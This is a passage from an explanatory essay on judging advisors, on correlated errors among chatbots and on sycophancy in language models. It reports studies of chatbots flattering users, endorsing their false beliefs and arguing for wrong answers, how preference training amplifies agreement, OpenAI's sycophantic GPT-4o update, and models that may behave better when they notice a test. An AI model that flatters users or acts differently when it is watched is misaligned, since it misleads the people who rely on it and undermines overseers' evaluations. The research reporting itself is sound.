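These results look worse than those from the dot experiments, in which people could partly tell good advisors from bad without feedback. Jones and colleagues also contrast them with a 2000 study by Yaniv and Kleinberger, in which participants guessed the years of historical events and heard an advisor's guess with a range around it. Those participants also adjusted to the advisor's quality without learning the answers. They may have noticed that a bad advisor gave very wide ranges or implausible dates, such as 1450 for the signing of the US Constitution. A good advisor's guess may also have helped them remember the right year.

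A chatbot that picks one of two answers can't be absurdly far off, and it can explain a wrong answer fluently. But the students also had less evidence to judge by than people usually do. The researchers chose the first four questions so that each student had confidently answered two correctly and two incorrectly. The always-right chatbot agreed with the two correct answers, and the never-right chatbot agreed with the two incorrect ones. Since each chatbot agreed with the student half the time, and the student had been about equally confident in all four answers, the student couldn't have told the chatbots apart by agreement, even weighted by confidence.

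The experiments therefore show that the arguments alone weren't enough to expose an advisor who was always wrong. They don't show that people fail to learn from agreement when agreement is informative. A user who is right 80% of the time would have more evidence for judging an advisor. But people tend to ask chatbots about things they don't know, and some of what they are sure of is false. In the experiments, 45% of the answers that participants gave with at least 90% confidence were wrong.

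Students did resist some of the falsehoods. Without feedback in the third experiment, the chatbot won 81% of early disagreements when it argued for the truth and 48% when it argued for a falsehood. Combining the experiments, Jones and colleagues estimate that arguing for the truth gave the chatbot an advantage of about 17 percentage points among people who were 90% confident, and about 1 point among people who were 50% confident. But students who had rejected a false argument didn't then distrust the chatbot that made it. They seem to have been sure enough to keep their own answer, but not sure enough to conclude that the chatbot was a bad advisor.

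When the chatbot disagreed with a participant, flattery was the only opening tactic that predicted success. Conversations it opened with flattery had about 2.5 times the odds of ending in a switch, after adjustment for how the participant had opened. The researchers had another model, GPT-5.5, label each conversation for features such as mathematics, appeals to authority and flattery, after checking a sample of labels against human ones. They did not assign flattery at random, so the association may partly reflect the chatbot flattering participants who already seemed open to persuasion.

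The chatbot praised the person while contradicting her view, a kind of flattery that the pleasing rate doesn't measure. A client who watches only for constant agreement could miss it, and might even take the contradiction as a sign of candor.

Participants couldn't tell why a chatbot was wrong. After the first experiment, those who had talked to the never-right chatbot thought it was about as likely to have made honest errors (5.7 on a seven-point scale) as to have been told to argue for wrong answers (5.9). In the second experiment, students who got no feedback thought the never-right chatbot was less likely to have made errors than the half-right one.

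Whether an advisor is ignorant or deliberately misleading matters to a client deciding what to ask next. An advisor who is ignorant about physics may still be sound on rents, but one instructed to mislead her could do so on any subject. The advisor's record offered a clue to people who were told the right answers. Someone guessing at random between two answers will get four in a row wrong only one time in 16, so an advisor who does this may well know the right answers and be avoiding them. Tricky questions weaken the clue, because an honest advisor who shares a common misconception can also be wrong every time. Ordinary chatbots aren't usually instructed to argue for a false answer, and their mistakes may be easier or harder to spot than these deliberate ones.

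## When does a second opinion add anything?

A client who can't tell whether one advisor is right can ask others. Ideally, the advisors' errors are unrelated. If five such advisors are each right 70% of the time on yes-or-no questions, the majority will be right 84% of the time. With 11 advisors this rises to 92%, and with 25 it rises to 98%.

The French mathematician Condorcet published the general result in 1785. If each voter is more often right than wrong and they judge independently, the majority becomes more reliable as the group grows, and its chance of being right approaches 100%. If the voters are more often wrong than right, the majority is less reliable than a single voter. For example, the majority of five independent advisors who are each right 40% of the time is right only 32% of the time.

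The size of the majority matters too. Each answer from an advisor who is right 70% of the time shifts the odds by a factor of 2.3, and a yes and a no cancel out. A three-to-two vote is therefore worth only one advisor's answer, while five yeses multiply the odds by 69 and raise a client's confidence from 50% to 99%.

### Advisors who make the same mistakes

Five advisors may have read the same trade report, trained at the same school or stand to earn the same commission. Their errors will then tend to fall on the same questions. The correlation between two advisors' errors, *r*, is 0 if one advisor's errors tell you nothing about the other's, and 1 if they are always wrong together. A group of *n* advisors carries about as much information as this number of independent ones:

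*n* / (1 + (*n* − 1)*r*)

Five advisors whose errors correlate at 0.6 are worth 5 / 3.4, or about 1.5, independent advisors. Adding more hardly helps, because the total cannot exceed 1/*r*, where *r* is the correlation, or about 1.7 here.

The formula comes from how much the number of right answers varies from question to question. *Multi-agent Scaling Across Disjunctive and Compensatory Tasks* (2026) explains that correlation multiplies the variance of the vote count by 1 + (*n* − 1)*r*, so a large group with related errors is as erratic as a small independent one. The formula assumes that the advisors are equally accurate and, as Kohli (2026) notes in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, that every pair has about the same correlation. If four of the advisors tend to make the same errors and the fifth errs independently, the fifth's answer is worth more than the average correlation suggests.

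The formula also doesn't account for why the errors are correlated. Suppose the five advisors all repeat the same trade report on 60% of questions and judge separately on the rest, and that the report and each advisor's own judgment are right 70% of the time. Their errors correlate at 0.6, and their majority is right 75% of the time. If all five say yes, they have probably repeated the report, so a client who started at even odds should be only 73% sure. A vote of four yes and one no is stronger evidence because it shows that they judged separately, and after it she should be 93% sure.

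### Advisors who echo the client

Advisors who have never met and share no sources can still make the same mistakes if they all repeat what the client told them. Suppose the woman with the bakery is 60% sure of her plan and tells five friends about it. They all say yes. If she treats them as independent judges who are right 70% of the time, she will become 99% sure. But if all five would have said yes to anything she proposed, their answers give her no new information, and she should still be 60% sure.

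Less extreme flattery also makes a yes much weaker evidence. If each friend independently has a pleasing rate of 0.7 and a competence of 0.7, five yeses should raise her belief to 75%. If four say yes and one says no, her belief should fall to 53%, because the no outweighs the four yeses.

Advisors who flatter the same person tend to be wrong when she is, so their errors are correlated even if they have nothing else in common. If the woman is also right 70% of the time, her friends' errors will correlate at 0.49, the square of their pleasing rate. She could remove this correlation by not telling them what she thinks, but that wouldn't help with advisors who had all read the same misleading report.

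### Can a dependent opinion add weight?

Philosophers disagree about this. Goldman's rule, described earlier, is that a second believer adds nothing if he would have agreed just as readily with a falsehood. For example, Goldman holds that a rumor doesn't become more credible when a fourth person repeats it if all four only passed on what they heard.

Coady (2007), in *When experts disagree*, denies that opinions must be independent to add weight. He argues that Goldman's proof depends on an illegitimate assumption, and he gives a qualified defense of going by the numbers. But he finds some truth in Goldman's principle, and he illustrates it with economists' work on information cascades, in which people follow those who chose before them. Suppose investors decide one after another whether to back the bakery. Each has private evidence that is right 70% of the time, can see the earlier decisions,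 and goes by her own evidence if the evidence is evenly split. If the first two invest, the third should too, even if her own evidence is against it, because two pieces of evidence outweigh one. Everyone after her will reason the same way, so twenty investors provide no more evidence than the first two.

Jennifer Lackey went further in 2013 and rejected the principle that wholly dependent opinions add no support. Barnett, in *Belief Dependence*, explains her argument using a logic exam in which Anna and Beth give different answers and Chad copies Beth. Lackey argues that Chad's answer can still add support, because he may have checked Beth's solution first, or at least satisfied himself that she is good at logic. Either would make their shared answer more likely to be correct. She agrees that his answer adds nothing if he copied blindly, but in her view that is because he formed his belief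 irrationally, so no special rule about dependence is needed.

Barnett replies that a second opinion may add nothing even when it comes from a careful, rational person. Suppose millions of people tell the sex of chickens by their strut, and one woman does it by their head movements. Each method is right 90% of the time, and nobody misapplies either. If the millions say that a chicken is male and the woman says it is female, an onlooker should give each answer a 50% chance. The millions didn't copy one another, but anyone who had heard one of them could have predicted what the rest would say. Barnett concludes that an opinion adds nothing if it was certain in advance to agree with one already heard.

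Under Goldman's rule, a second advisor's agreement can add nothing even if it wasn't certain in advance, but an advisor who is only partly dependent may add weight. Alves and Posselt, in *Desacordo e deferência a especialistas*, give the example of two experts who base their opinions on the same new book. A layperson has more reason to believe the two together than either one alone, because each used their own expertise to judge the book.

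How much a partly dependent opinion adds depends on how likely the reviewer is to object. Suppose an analyst who is right 90% of the time gives the woman an answer, and an accountant who reviews his work never rejects a correct answer and catches half of the wrong ones. If she started at even odds, the analyst's answer should bring her belief to 90%, and the accountant's approval should raise it to 95%. An equally accurate analyst who worked separately and reached the same answer would raise it to 99%. But if the accountant caught 95% of wrong answers, his approval would raise her belief more than the second analyst's agreement would, even though he started from the first analyst's work.

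The client therefore needs something slightly different from statistical independence. In *The Epistemic Value of Expert Autonomy*, Dellsén offers a proof that agreement among experts who decide for themselves is more reliable, other things being equal. He mentions a doctor who sets aside a colleague's diagnosis when giving a second opinion. In *The Value of Independence between Experts*, Wright (2024) objects that the proof assumes independent and dependent groups are equally likely to agree on a true claim. Dependent experts agree more often overall, so under this assumption all their extra agreement is on false claims. Assuming instead that both groups are equally likely to agree on a false claim would reverse the result.

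Wright still values experts who think for themselves because, if their skills and knowledge differ, they can raise a wider range of objections. Ten identical experts who decided separately would be like one expert checking the same evidence ten times.

### Asking another chatbot, or the same one twice

Chatbots from different companies may not be independent advisors, because they tend to make the same mistakes. Kim, Garg and colleagues tested more than 350 models in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025). In one set of multiple-choice questions, when two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with 33% if they had picked wrong answers at random. In another set, they matched 42% of the time, compared with 13% at random. Errors were more similar between models from the same company, and also between more accurate models, even from different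 companies. Better chatbots may therefore be less useful for checking one another.

Kohli tested nine models from seven developers on whether one sentence followed from another, contradicted it or did neither. Their errors had an average correlation of 0.39, which made the nine worth about 2.2 independent judges. When all nine agreed, they were right 91% of the time, whereas nine independent judges who agreed would have been right more than 99.9% of the time. All nine models were wrong on 51 of the 1,000 questions.

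Some of those errors are debatable, because Kohli counted as correct whatever answer most of 100 people had chosen, and he deliberately included many questions on which people disagreed. But the models together were also worth only about two independent judges on three other sets of questions, including one on which they were right 93% of the time.

Kohli also found that the best single model did about as well as the panel or better. On the first set of questions, the panel was right 72.0% of the time and the best model 71.8%. That comparison is a little unfair to the panel, because a user rarely knows beforehand which model will be best. The average model was right about 68% of the time, so someone choosing a model at random would have gained about four percentage points by using the panel's vote instead.

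The results are similar on other subjects. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) reports that models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong option 87% of the time. A majority vote of 15 models was right 84.3% of the time, compared with 90.5% for the best model. At least one model had the right answer on 98.4% of questions, but the vote often failed to select it. Li and Hai (2026), in *State-dependent error correlations shape voting thresholds in committees of AI agents*, analyzed 174,384 votes by 28 models. Their statistical model predicted committee votes better when it allowed for shared errors. It also implies that, because of shared errors, adding voters can't reduce the error rate below a certain minimum.

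A second chatbot can still be useful. Suppose two chatbots are each right 80% of the time on yes-or-no questions, and their errors have a correlation of 0.39. When they agree, they will be right 87% of the time, slightly more often than either alone, compared with 94% if their errors were unrelated. When they disagree, the user's confidence in the first chatbot's answer should drop from 80% to 50%, which is a good reason to look the answer up.

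Asking the same chatbot again usually adds much less. *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models* (2026) tested small models on Fermi estimates, rough numerical guesses about quantities that are hard to look up. Thirty answers from one model were worth about 1.1 independent answers, and thirty from different models about 1.65. Averaging one model's repeated answers removed their random variation but left the error in its typical answer to each question.

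Asking the same question repeatedly works better when there are many possible wrong answers. Suppose a chatbot gets a long calculation right 40% of the time and otherwise makes a different mistake each time. If a user asks it often enough, the right answer will be the most common one, even though most of the answers are wrong. A yes-or-no question has only one wrong answer, so a chatbot that is right 40% of the time will usually give the wrong answer more often than the right one.

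Even two chatbots whose errors on an exam were unrelated could both endorse the same user's mistake, if both tend to agree with users.

### When an AI system corrects a human advisor

A second opinion is most useful when it catches a mistake, but clients may not give it much credit for doing so. In *Asymmetric Trust Effects of Corrective AI in Expert Advisory Workflows*, Kim, Daneshi and colleagues (2026) had 157 people play students planning their courses with a human advisor. In half of the versions, the student chose an invalid course and the advisor initially missed it. The advisor caught the mistake by checking a rule book, by calling on an AI assistant, or through an alert from an AI assistant that automatically monitored the conversation. Every student ended up with a valid schedule.

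Participants trusted the advisor less after he made a mistake, even though it did no lasting harm. Without AI, they rated his trustworthiness at 84.6 out of 100 if he made no mistake and 63.9 if he made one and corrected it himself. When he called on the AI assistant, the ratings were 83.3 and 67.3. The loss of trust tended to be smaller with AI, but the difference wasn't statistically significant, and the study was too small to rule out a modest effect.

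The AI assistant gained no trust by catching the mistake. Participants had little to judge it by, since they saw it only once and it didn't explain its reasoning. It was also always right, so the experiment can't show how they would have reacted to a false alarm.

It is reasonable to think less of an advisor who has just made a mistake, but participants were also less willing to use him again, even when he had found the mistake himself. If real clients react the same way, an advisor who wants to keep their business has a reason not to check his work in front of them or invite a second opinion.

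## Does a chatbot have a stake in pleasing its user?

Flattery helps a friend keep a friendship and an auditor keep a contract, but it is less obvious what a chatbot would gain from it. The chatbot might want the user's approval and choose its answers to get it. Its training might have given it a tendency to agree, whether or not it wants anything. Or the company that sells it might earn more when users like its answers.

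The formula for a pleasing advisor contains only probabilities, so it applies to a chatbot that tends to please its user even if the chatbot has no stake in doing so. Suppose a chatbot is right 90% of the time when the user keeps her view to herself, but endorses her view in 46% of the cases where she states it and is wrong. It would have made the same mistake in 10% of those cases anyway, so it switches to her view in (0.46 − 0.1) / 0.9, or 40%, of the cases where it would otherwise have disagreed. Its yes should therefore about double the odds that her view is right.

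If a chatbot agrees with users to win their approval, it should agree less when they won't see its answer. Shapira, Cheng and Orgad (2026), in *Is Sycophancy a Form of In-Context Updating?*, tested this on GPT-5.6 Terra, GPT-5.6 Luna, Claude Opus 5 and Claude Sonnet 5. They added a user's mistaken belief to factual multiple-choice questions and told the model either that the user would see its answer and might reply, or that only an independent grader would see it. The mistaken belief shifted the answers by about the same amount in both cases, although separate checks showed that the models understood who the audience was. This is evidence against a calculated bid for approval, at least on factual questions, but a trained habit of agreeing could still persist when the user won't see the answer.

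### Where approval enters the training

Developers first train a model on a very large amount of text and then on examples of good answers. In the next stage, preference training, people compare two answers to the same question and choose the one they like better. They can't rate every answer the chatbot might give, so developers train a second model, called a reward model, to predict their choices by giving each answer a score. In the usual version, the difference between two scores is the logarithm of the odds that a rater will choose the first answer. If raters choose it 60% of the time, the difference is ln(0.6 / 0.4), or about 0.41. Finally, developers adjust the chatbot to make high-scoring answers more likely, while limiting how much it changes from the model they started with.

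Approval enters with the raters' choices, and the last step can magnify it. Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, analyze an idealized version in which

new probability of an answer ∝ old probability × e^(*β* × score)

where *β* measures how hard the developer pushes for high scores. Suppose a chatbot agrees with a certain false belief 20% of the time before this training, and raters choose the agreeing answer over the correction 60% of the time. To keep the arithmetic simple, suppose also that all agreeing answers get one score and all corrections another. With *β* at 1, the chatbot will end up agreeing 27% of the time. With *β* at 5, it will agree 65% of the time. If raters had chosen the correction 60% of the time instead, the same pressure would have cut agreement to 3%. So a slight preference among raters can produce a chatbot that mostly agrees, or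 one that hardly ever does.

If the chatbot had initially agreed with the false belief only once in 1,000 times, training with *β* at 5 would raise that rate to less than 1%. A model that consistently gets a fact right is therefore much harder to train into agreeing with a false belief than one that answers inconsistently.

Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia suggest two reasons why raters might favor agreement. An agreeing answer can feel more supportive even to a rater who doesn't share the user's belief, or the rater may hold the same misconception as the user. They conjecture, but haven't tested, that if the second reason is important, there will be more sycophancy when the person who asks a question also rates the answers.

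### What raters reward

Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2023) produced the best-known early evidence in *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models*, finding sycophancy in all five assistants they tested. Claude 1.3, for instance, wrongly admitted to a mistake on 98% of questions when a user asked if it was sure. They then looked for a cause in 15,000 pairs of answers that people had compared for Anthropic. Other things being equal, raters were somewhat more likely to choose an answer that matched the user's beliefs, though they also favored truthful answers.

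The researchers also tested the reward model behind Claude 2 on 266 misconceptions. It scored a persuasive answer that agreed with the user above a bare correction 95% of the time. A correction that explained the mistake usually scored higher than the agreeing answer, but on the hardest misconceptions it scored lower 45% of the time. Human raters also chose the truthful answer less reliably as the misconceptions got harder. This was a severe test, because the researchers had picked each agreeing answer from 4,096 candidates for its high score, and the raters couldn't look anything up.

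Some kinds of sycophancy rose while Anthropic trained Claude 2 using these scores, but choosing the highest-scoring of several answers reduced other kinds. The model was already sycophantic before this training began, so raters' preferences can't be the whole explanation.

Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia later used public reward models to score answers to a set of questions in which the user was wrong. For each question, they scored 64 answers that agreed with the user and 64 that corrected the user. The agreeing answers had the higher average score on roughly 30% to 40% of the questions. When the researchers had a model write several answers and kept the highest-scoring one, agreement with the user became more common on those questions and less common on the rest, as the theory predicts.

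Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues (2026), in *From Preference Data to Personalization*, examined the human choices to see whether the user had deserved agreement. In Anthropic's data and in votes from Chatbot Arena, a public site where users compare models, raters chose the more agreeable answer about 59% of the time, excluding ties. That is close to the 60% in the example above, but in much of this data the user was right. When the user made an invalid moral or interpersonal claim, Chatbot Arena raters still favored the more agreeable answer by 23 percentage points. In a third collection, annotators in five countries favored the less agreeable answer by 2 points. A developer's choice of raters may therefore matter as much as the decision to use ratings at all. Bhattacharjee and colleagues add that a model could learn from justified agreement that agreement in general is rewarded, but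 they didn't train any models on these ratings to test this.

Developers can also use AI models as raters. The same researchers asked Claude Opus to write grading instructions for values such as supportiveness and social harmony, without mentioning sycophancy. The instructions for social harmony rewarded answers that "avoid contentious corrections even when the user is factually wrong." For each of 20 values, the researchers trained a small Llama model with instructions that promoted the value and again with instructions that promoted its opposite. Training that promoted the values produced unwarranted agreement 39.9% of the time on average, compared with 36.9% for training that promoted their opposites. The gap appeared for all 20 values and grew during training. But the researchers had picked those values because they seemed likely to have this effect, and 20 values chosen at random showed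 no consistent pattern.

### The GPT-4o update

In April 2025, when about 500 million people were using ChatGPT each week, OpenAI released a sycophantic version of the chatbot and withdrew it within days. OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* says that the company gave too much weight to short-term feedback while trying to improve the model's default personality. OpenAI published a fuller account on May 2.

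According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the update combined several changes meant to make better use of user feedback, memory and newer data. One change added a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings of ChatGPT's answers. OpenAI had reason to think this signal useful, since a thumbs-down usually means something went wrong. But it believes the changes together weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. The ratings also come from the person who asked the question, and Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia would expect that arrangement to produce the most sycophancy.

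Before the release, OpenAI ran its standard tests, whose results generally looked good, and gave the model to a small number of users, who seemed to like it. Some of its expert testers said the model's behavior felt slightly off. None of the tests required for release measured sycophancy, although the company had been discussing the risk for some time. OpenAI gave the users' approval more weight than the testers' unease and released the model.

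The testers' unease was more independent evidence than the trial, which measured much the same thing that the new signal rewarded. A model that has learned to get thumbs-up ratings will also do well in a trial that counts them, so the trial was unlikely to catch the problem. The owner in Prendergast's model of yes-men makes a similar mistake when she checks a report against her own opinion.

OpenAI began the release on Thursday, April 24, and finished it the next day. By Sunday the company had decided that the model was behaving badly. Besides flattering people, the model was validating their doubts, fueling their anger and urging them to act on impulse. OpenAI changed the model's standing instructions that night. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

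Both accounts come from the company at fault, and neither describes an experiment that removed the changes one at a time, so the exact cause remains uncertain. They do show how a company's commercial stake can become a model's tendency to flatter. OpenAI treated users' approval as a sign of quality, both in training the model and in deciding to release it, which could produce a flatterer even if nobody there wanted one. Its commercial interest also worked against flattery, since it withdrew the update once the behavior became an embarrassment. OpenAI promised to test for sycophancy before future releases, let behavior problems block a launch, and give more weight to long-term satisfaction. Long-term satisfaction is still a form of approval, but users can judge bad advice better once they have had time to act on it.

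### What pushes the other way

Some training rewards don't depend on anyone's approval. A developer can run a model's program and reward the model only if the program works, or use software to check a mathematical proof. If such a reward still favored agreement, Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia note, the fault would lie in how the developer specified the check. But no software can check during training whether a particular bakery will cover its costs, or whether someone should leave her husband, and people are most likely to want a specific answer to questions like these.

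Developers can also train directly against sycophancy by subtracting points from any answer that endorses a user's false belief. In the earlier example, a penalty of 0.41 would exactly cancel the raters' preference and leave agreement at the original 20%. A larger penalty would reduce it further. Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia prove that a penalty of this kind is the smallest change to the training that stops it from increasing agreement, and they cite a 2024 experiment in which a similar penalty worked. The developer needs questions on which it knows the user is wrong and a reliable way to detect agreement. Agreement is hard to detect because an answer can support a belief through what it emphasizes, without explicitly endorsing it.

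### How agreeable are recent models?

Developers report progress in reducing sycophancy. Wizwand's *Sycophancy Evaluation on Offline Evaluation Set*, a second-hand listing of benchmark results, gives GPT-4o a sycophancy score of 14.5, compared with 5.2 for the main version of GPT-5 and 4 for the version that reasons at length. Anthropic says sycophancy is "markedly improved" in Claude Sonnet 5 compared with Sonnet 4.6, but it also reports slightly more "wet blanket" responses, which are too discouraging, dismissive or moralizing. If a chatbot discourages sound plans as well as bad ones, its objections become less informative, as the friend's would if he objected at random to seem candid.

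Anthropic also found that Sonnet 5 is significantly more likely than earlier models to mention that it may be taking a test. A model that behaves better when it recognizes a test could score lower on sycophancy than its usual behavior warrants. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) gives a similar but broader warning that finding no failures in its alignment tests doesn't establish that a model is reliable in other settings.

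Independent tests find that models differ greatly in how often they agree with users when they shouldn't. Bhattacharjee and colleagues, who work at Meta, gave 14 models from five companies more than 3,000 messages written to invite unwarranted agreement. The newest models were GPT-5.2, Gemini 3.1 Pro and the Claude 4.6 models. The rate of unwarranted agreement ranged from 0.2% for the best model to 48% for the worst. It also varied with the user, and was higher for the people who most needed contradicting. On average, models wrongly agreed 34% of the time with users who seemed closed to disagreement and 14% of the time with users who seemed open to it.

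Shapira, Cheng and Orgad report that when a user suggested a different answer, Claude Opus 5 adopted it 21% of the time and Sonnet 5 adopted it 78% of the time. These aren't rates of sycophancy, because in half of the cases the suggestion was correct and the model's first answer was wrong. But they suggest that Sonnet 5 is still very easy to sway on factual questions, despite the improvement Anthropic measured.

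### What a chatbot remembers about the user

Many chatbots now keep a profile of the user or refer to earlier conversations. A profile can make an answer more useful, but it also shows the model what the user would like to hear, even if she hasn't said so.

Bhattacharjee and colleagues tested this with invented users. Unwarranted agreement rose by an average of 7 percentage points when a one-paragraph profile of the user came directly before her message. It rose in all 14 models, by 0.3 points in Claude 4.6 Opus and by 21 points in GPT-4o mini. Someone else's profile made little difference, so the added text alone didn't cause the increase. When a long conversation separated the profile from the message, the total increase shrank to between 2.4 and 3.5 points.

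Even without a profile, a long personal conversation raised unwarranted agreement by about 2 points, including when the conversation came from a different invented user. A long series of science and coding questions lowered it slightly. A conversation's personal tone may therefore encourage agreement on its own.

For a rough sense of the profile effect, suppose a chatbot with a competence of 0.9 agrees with a user's false claims 20% of the time, and a profile raises that rate to 27%. The likelihood ratio of its "yes" then falls from about 4.6 to 3.4.

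*Interaction Context Often Increases Sycophancy in LLMs* (Jain, Park and colleagues, 2025) used two weeks of real conversations from 38 people. Memory profiles were again associated with the largest increases in agreement, including a 45% rise for Gemini 2.5 Pro, though the effects varied between models. The models moved closer to a user's outlook only when they could accurately infer it from the conversations. In its account of the GPT-4o update, OpenAI said it had seen memory make sycophancy worse in some cases but had no evidence as of May 2025 that it did so broadly. The two later studies make a broader effect more likely, but they don't show how large it is in ordinary use, where a profile may be incomplete or partly wrong.

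### When yielding is reasonable

A chatbot that changes its answer to agree with a user isn't necessarily being sycophantic. The user often has information that the chatbot lacks, such as the rent on her shop or what her doctor said last week, and even her opinion alone can be evidence. Suppose a chatbot is 80% confident in an answer, and a user who is right 70% of the time on such questions gives a different one. If her errors are unrelated to the chatbot's, its confidence should fall to 63%, and it should keep its answer. If she is right 90% of the time, its confidence should fall to 31%, and it should switch to hers.

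Atwell, Heydari and colleagues (2025), in *BASIL*, tried to separate reasonable updating from flattery. They asked models how likely an outcome was, such as a particular result of a negotiation, using three versions of the question. One gave no opinion, another said that a named stranger believed in the outcome, and the third had the user say "I believe" it. If the stranger's belief also shifted a model's estimate, that shift could be a response to evidence. The extra shift when the belief was the user's is a better measure of sycophancy.

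The user's opinion shifted the larger commercial models only slightly more than a stranger's did, but it shifted some of the smallest models much more. Compared with a stranger's opinion, the user's multiplied the odds by an extra factor of about 1.07 for Claude Haiku 4.5, about 1.08 for GPT-4o mini, and almost 1.9 for a Llama model with 3 billion parameters. GPT-4o mini shifted mainly because someone had an opinion, and whose opinion it was mattered much less. These models are mostly small or old, and a user who knows the situation first-hand might reasonably deserve more weight than a stranger.

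Atwell and colleagues also compared the models' estimates with a Bayesian standard built from the models' own figures. Suppose a model gives an outcome a 40% chance, and estimates that a certain piece of evidence would turn up 60% of the time if the outcome were going to happen and 30% of the time if it weren't. By Bayes' rule, its estimate should be 57% given the evidence. If its estimate is 75% once the user has given her opinion, it is 18 points too high by its own figures.

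By this measure, a user's opinion usually increased a model's error if the model had already overreacted to the evidence, but often reduced it if the model had underreacted. Atwell and colleagues describe the second case as being right for the wrong reason. The standard measures consistency rather than truth, and it gives the user's opinion no weight, so it treats even a sensible allowance for her knowledge as an error. The comparison with the stranger is therefore the better test of flattery.

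They also trained the smallest Llama model to give answers closer to the Bayesian standard. In one version of the training, the extra factor for the user's opinion fell from 3.2 to 1.1, largely because a stranger's opinion, which had barely moved the model before, now almost doubled the odds.

Shapira, Cheng and Orgad argue that factual sycophancy is a failure of a generally useful ability to revise answers in light of new information. The four recent models they tested followed a false claim more often when it came from an apparently credible source, such as an expert or a reference work, than when it came from the user. The models also followed the user more often than they followed a neutral third party, which is consistent with the finding in *BASIL*. When the user and a credible source backed different wrong answers, models that changed their answer mostly sided with the source.

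The models that yielded less to users also yielded less to good sources. Opus 5 adopted 21% of users' suggestions and only 27% of suggestions from sources described as trustworthy. For Sonnet 5, the figures were 78% and 98%. Each model was only about a quarter more likely to follow a trustworthy source than a user, so Opus 5 seems to resist suggestions more than Sonnet 5 without being much better at judging their source. Telling a model not to be sycophantic also made it less responsive to both users and good sources.

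The researchers tested whether the two behaviors share internal parts in two small open models, Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen 2.5 7B. They set to zero the 1,000 weights, about one in ten million, that contributed most to deference to users and mattered little for other tasks. Sycophancy fell, even on new questions and with new wording, while reading, factual recall and coding were largely unaffected. But the models also became less willing to accept corrections from reliable sources. When the researchers repeated the search using only examples of updating from reliable sources, about a third of the weights they found were the same. Two searches for sycophancy with different examples shared 70% to 85% of their weights, so the two behaviors overlap substantially but far from completely.

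Training might therefore be able to reduce one behavior and keep the other, though the researchers didn't find a method that does this. They also found no consistent evidence that the same parts produce excessive praise for a user's work or excessive support for her moral views, so reducing factual sycophancy might not change those behaviors.

A chatbot that takes a user's opinion into account is no longer an independent advisor, even if it gives that opinion exactly the right weight. Suppose the woman has good reasons to be 70% sure that her bakery will cover its costs, and the chatbot has separate information that alone would justify a 40% chance. The chatbot combines the two and tells her 61%. She should lower her belief to 61%. But if she treats its answer as independent evidence, she will count her own opinion twice and raise her belief to 78%.

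## What does an agreeable chatbot do to trust, beliefs and choices?

This double counting should make users too sure of themselves. Several teams have tested this, and their results seem to conflict. In one set of experiments, people who discussed a quarrel with an agreeable chatbot became more convinced that they had been right. In another, people who discussed a decision with one moved away from the choice they had been leaning toward.

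### How often do chatbots take the user's side?

In *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026) first measured how often 11 models approve of what a user has done or plans to do. They used 3,027 requests for personal advice that people had already answered, mostly on Reddit. They also used 2,000 posts from a Reddit forum where people describe a dispute and readers vote on who was in the wrong, choosing only posts where the vote went against the writer. Finally, they used 6,560 statements that mention a questionable act, such as copying a supervisor's signature onto a document.

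The paper's headline figure, that the models affirmed users' actions 49% more often than people did, is a difference in percentage points. A preprint with the same title (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2025) gives the numbers behind it. On the advice requests, people affirmed the user 39% of the time and the models 77% to 94% of the time, or 87% on average. The gap is 48 points, so the models affirmed users more than twice as often. The models also affirmed 51% of the forum writers and 47% of the doubtful acts.

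The 49 appears to be the average of 48, 51 and 47. If so, the calculation uses a human rate of zero for the last two sets. The human rate on the forum was zero only because the researchers had picked posts that readers condemned, and the figures for the doubtful acts include no human answers.

All these rates exclude answers that didn't clearly take a side, which were most of the answers to the advice requests. Counting every answer to those requests, the models explicitly approved about 25% of the time and people 12%. The two differed more in how often they objected, and an objection is the most informative answer a pleasing advisor can give. People explicitly withheld approval in 19% of their answers, and the models in only 3%.

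If the forum readers' verdicts are correct, a model that clears 51% of the writers who were in the wrong is like an advisor who flatters half the time, so its approval can at most double the odds that a writer was in the right.

Maier, Wong and colleagues (2026), in *People prefer AI to human advice in multi-turn conversations*, object that Reddit may be an unfair standard because its users expect each other to argue. However, Cheng and colleagues got similar results with paid online workers as judges. Maier and colleagues set up a more even comparison with 572 people. Some had to decide how to split a possible £97 lottery prize between themselves and a malaria charity, either without advice or after discussing it in a live chat with ChatGPT-5.5 or another participant, who had much the same instructions as the chatbot.

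The chatbot affirmed the person's plan, openly or by implication, in 87% of conversations, compared with 47% for human advisors. Both rarely objected outright (0% and 3%). The human advisors were mostly noncommittal and wrote about 65 words per conversation, while the chatbot wrote 525.

When the researchers asked the chatbot directly how to split the prize, it gave the whole £97 to charity all 20 times. When it suggested an amount to a participant, it suggested about £37 on average, almost the same as the human advisors' £36. It seems to have shifted its suggestion toward the participant's view, much as Prendergast's employee shifted his estimate toward the owner's.

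### Surer of being right

Cheng and colleagues then ran three experiments with 2,405 Americans to see what such approval does. Each participant got a reply that either took their side or said they were in the wrong. In the first two experiments, participants imagined themselves in one of four disputes from the forum. The forum had blamed the writer in all four, while GPT-4o had said the writer was not at fault. In one dispute, a man's sister-in-law learned at Christmas that his wife was pregnant, three weeks after her own miscarriage. In the third experiment, participants described a real conflict of their own and discussed it with a chatbot for eight rounds.

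The table shows how much higher or lower participants scored on a seven-point scale after the agreeable reply than after the critical one. Repair meant apologizing, trying to make things better or changing their own behavior.

| Experiment | Participants | Feeling in the right | Willingness to repair |
|---|---|---|---|
| Imagined dispute, warm or neutral tone | 804 | +2.04 | −1.45 |
| Imagined dispute, reply labeled human or AI | 801 | +1.53 | −1.03 |
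| Real dispute, live chat | 800 | +1.04 | −0.49 |

In messages to the other person in the dispute, 75% of participants who had read the critical reply apologized or admitted fault, compared with 50% of those who had read the agreeable one. A friendlier tone did not detectably change how right people felt or how willing they were to make amends. People trusted a reply more if they thought a person had written it, but a reply labeled as AI swayed them just as much.

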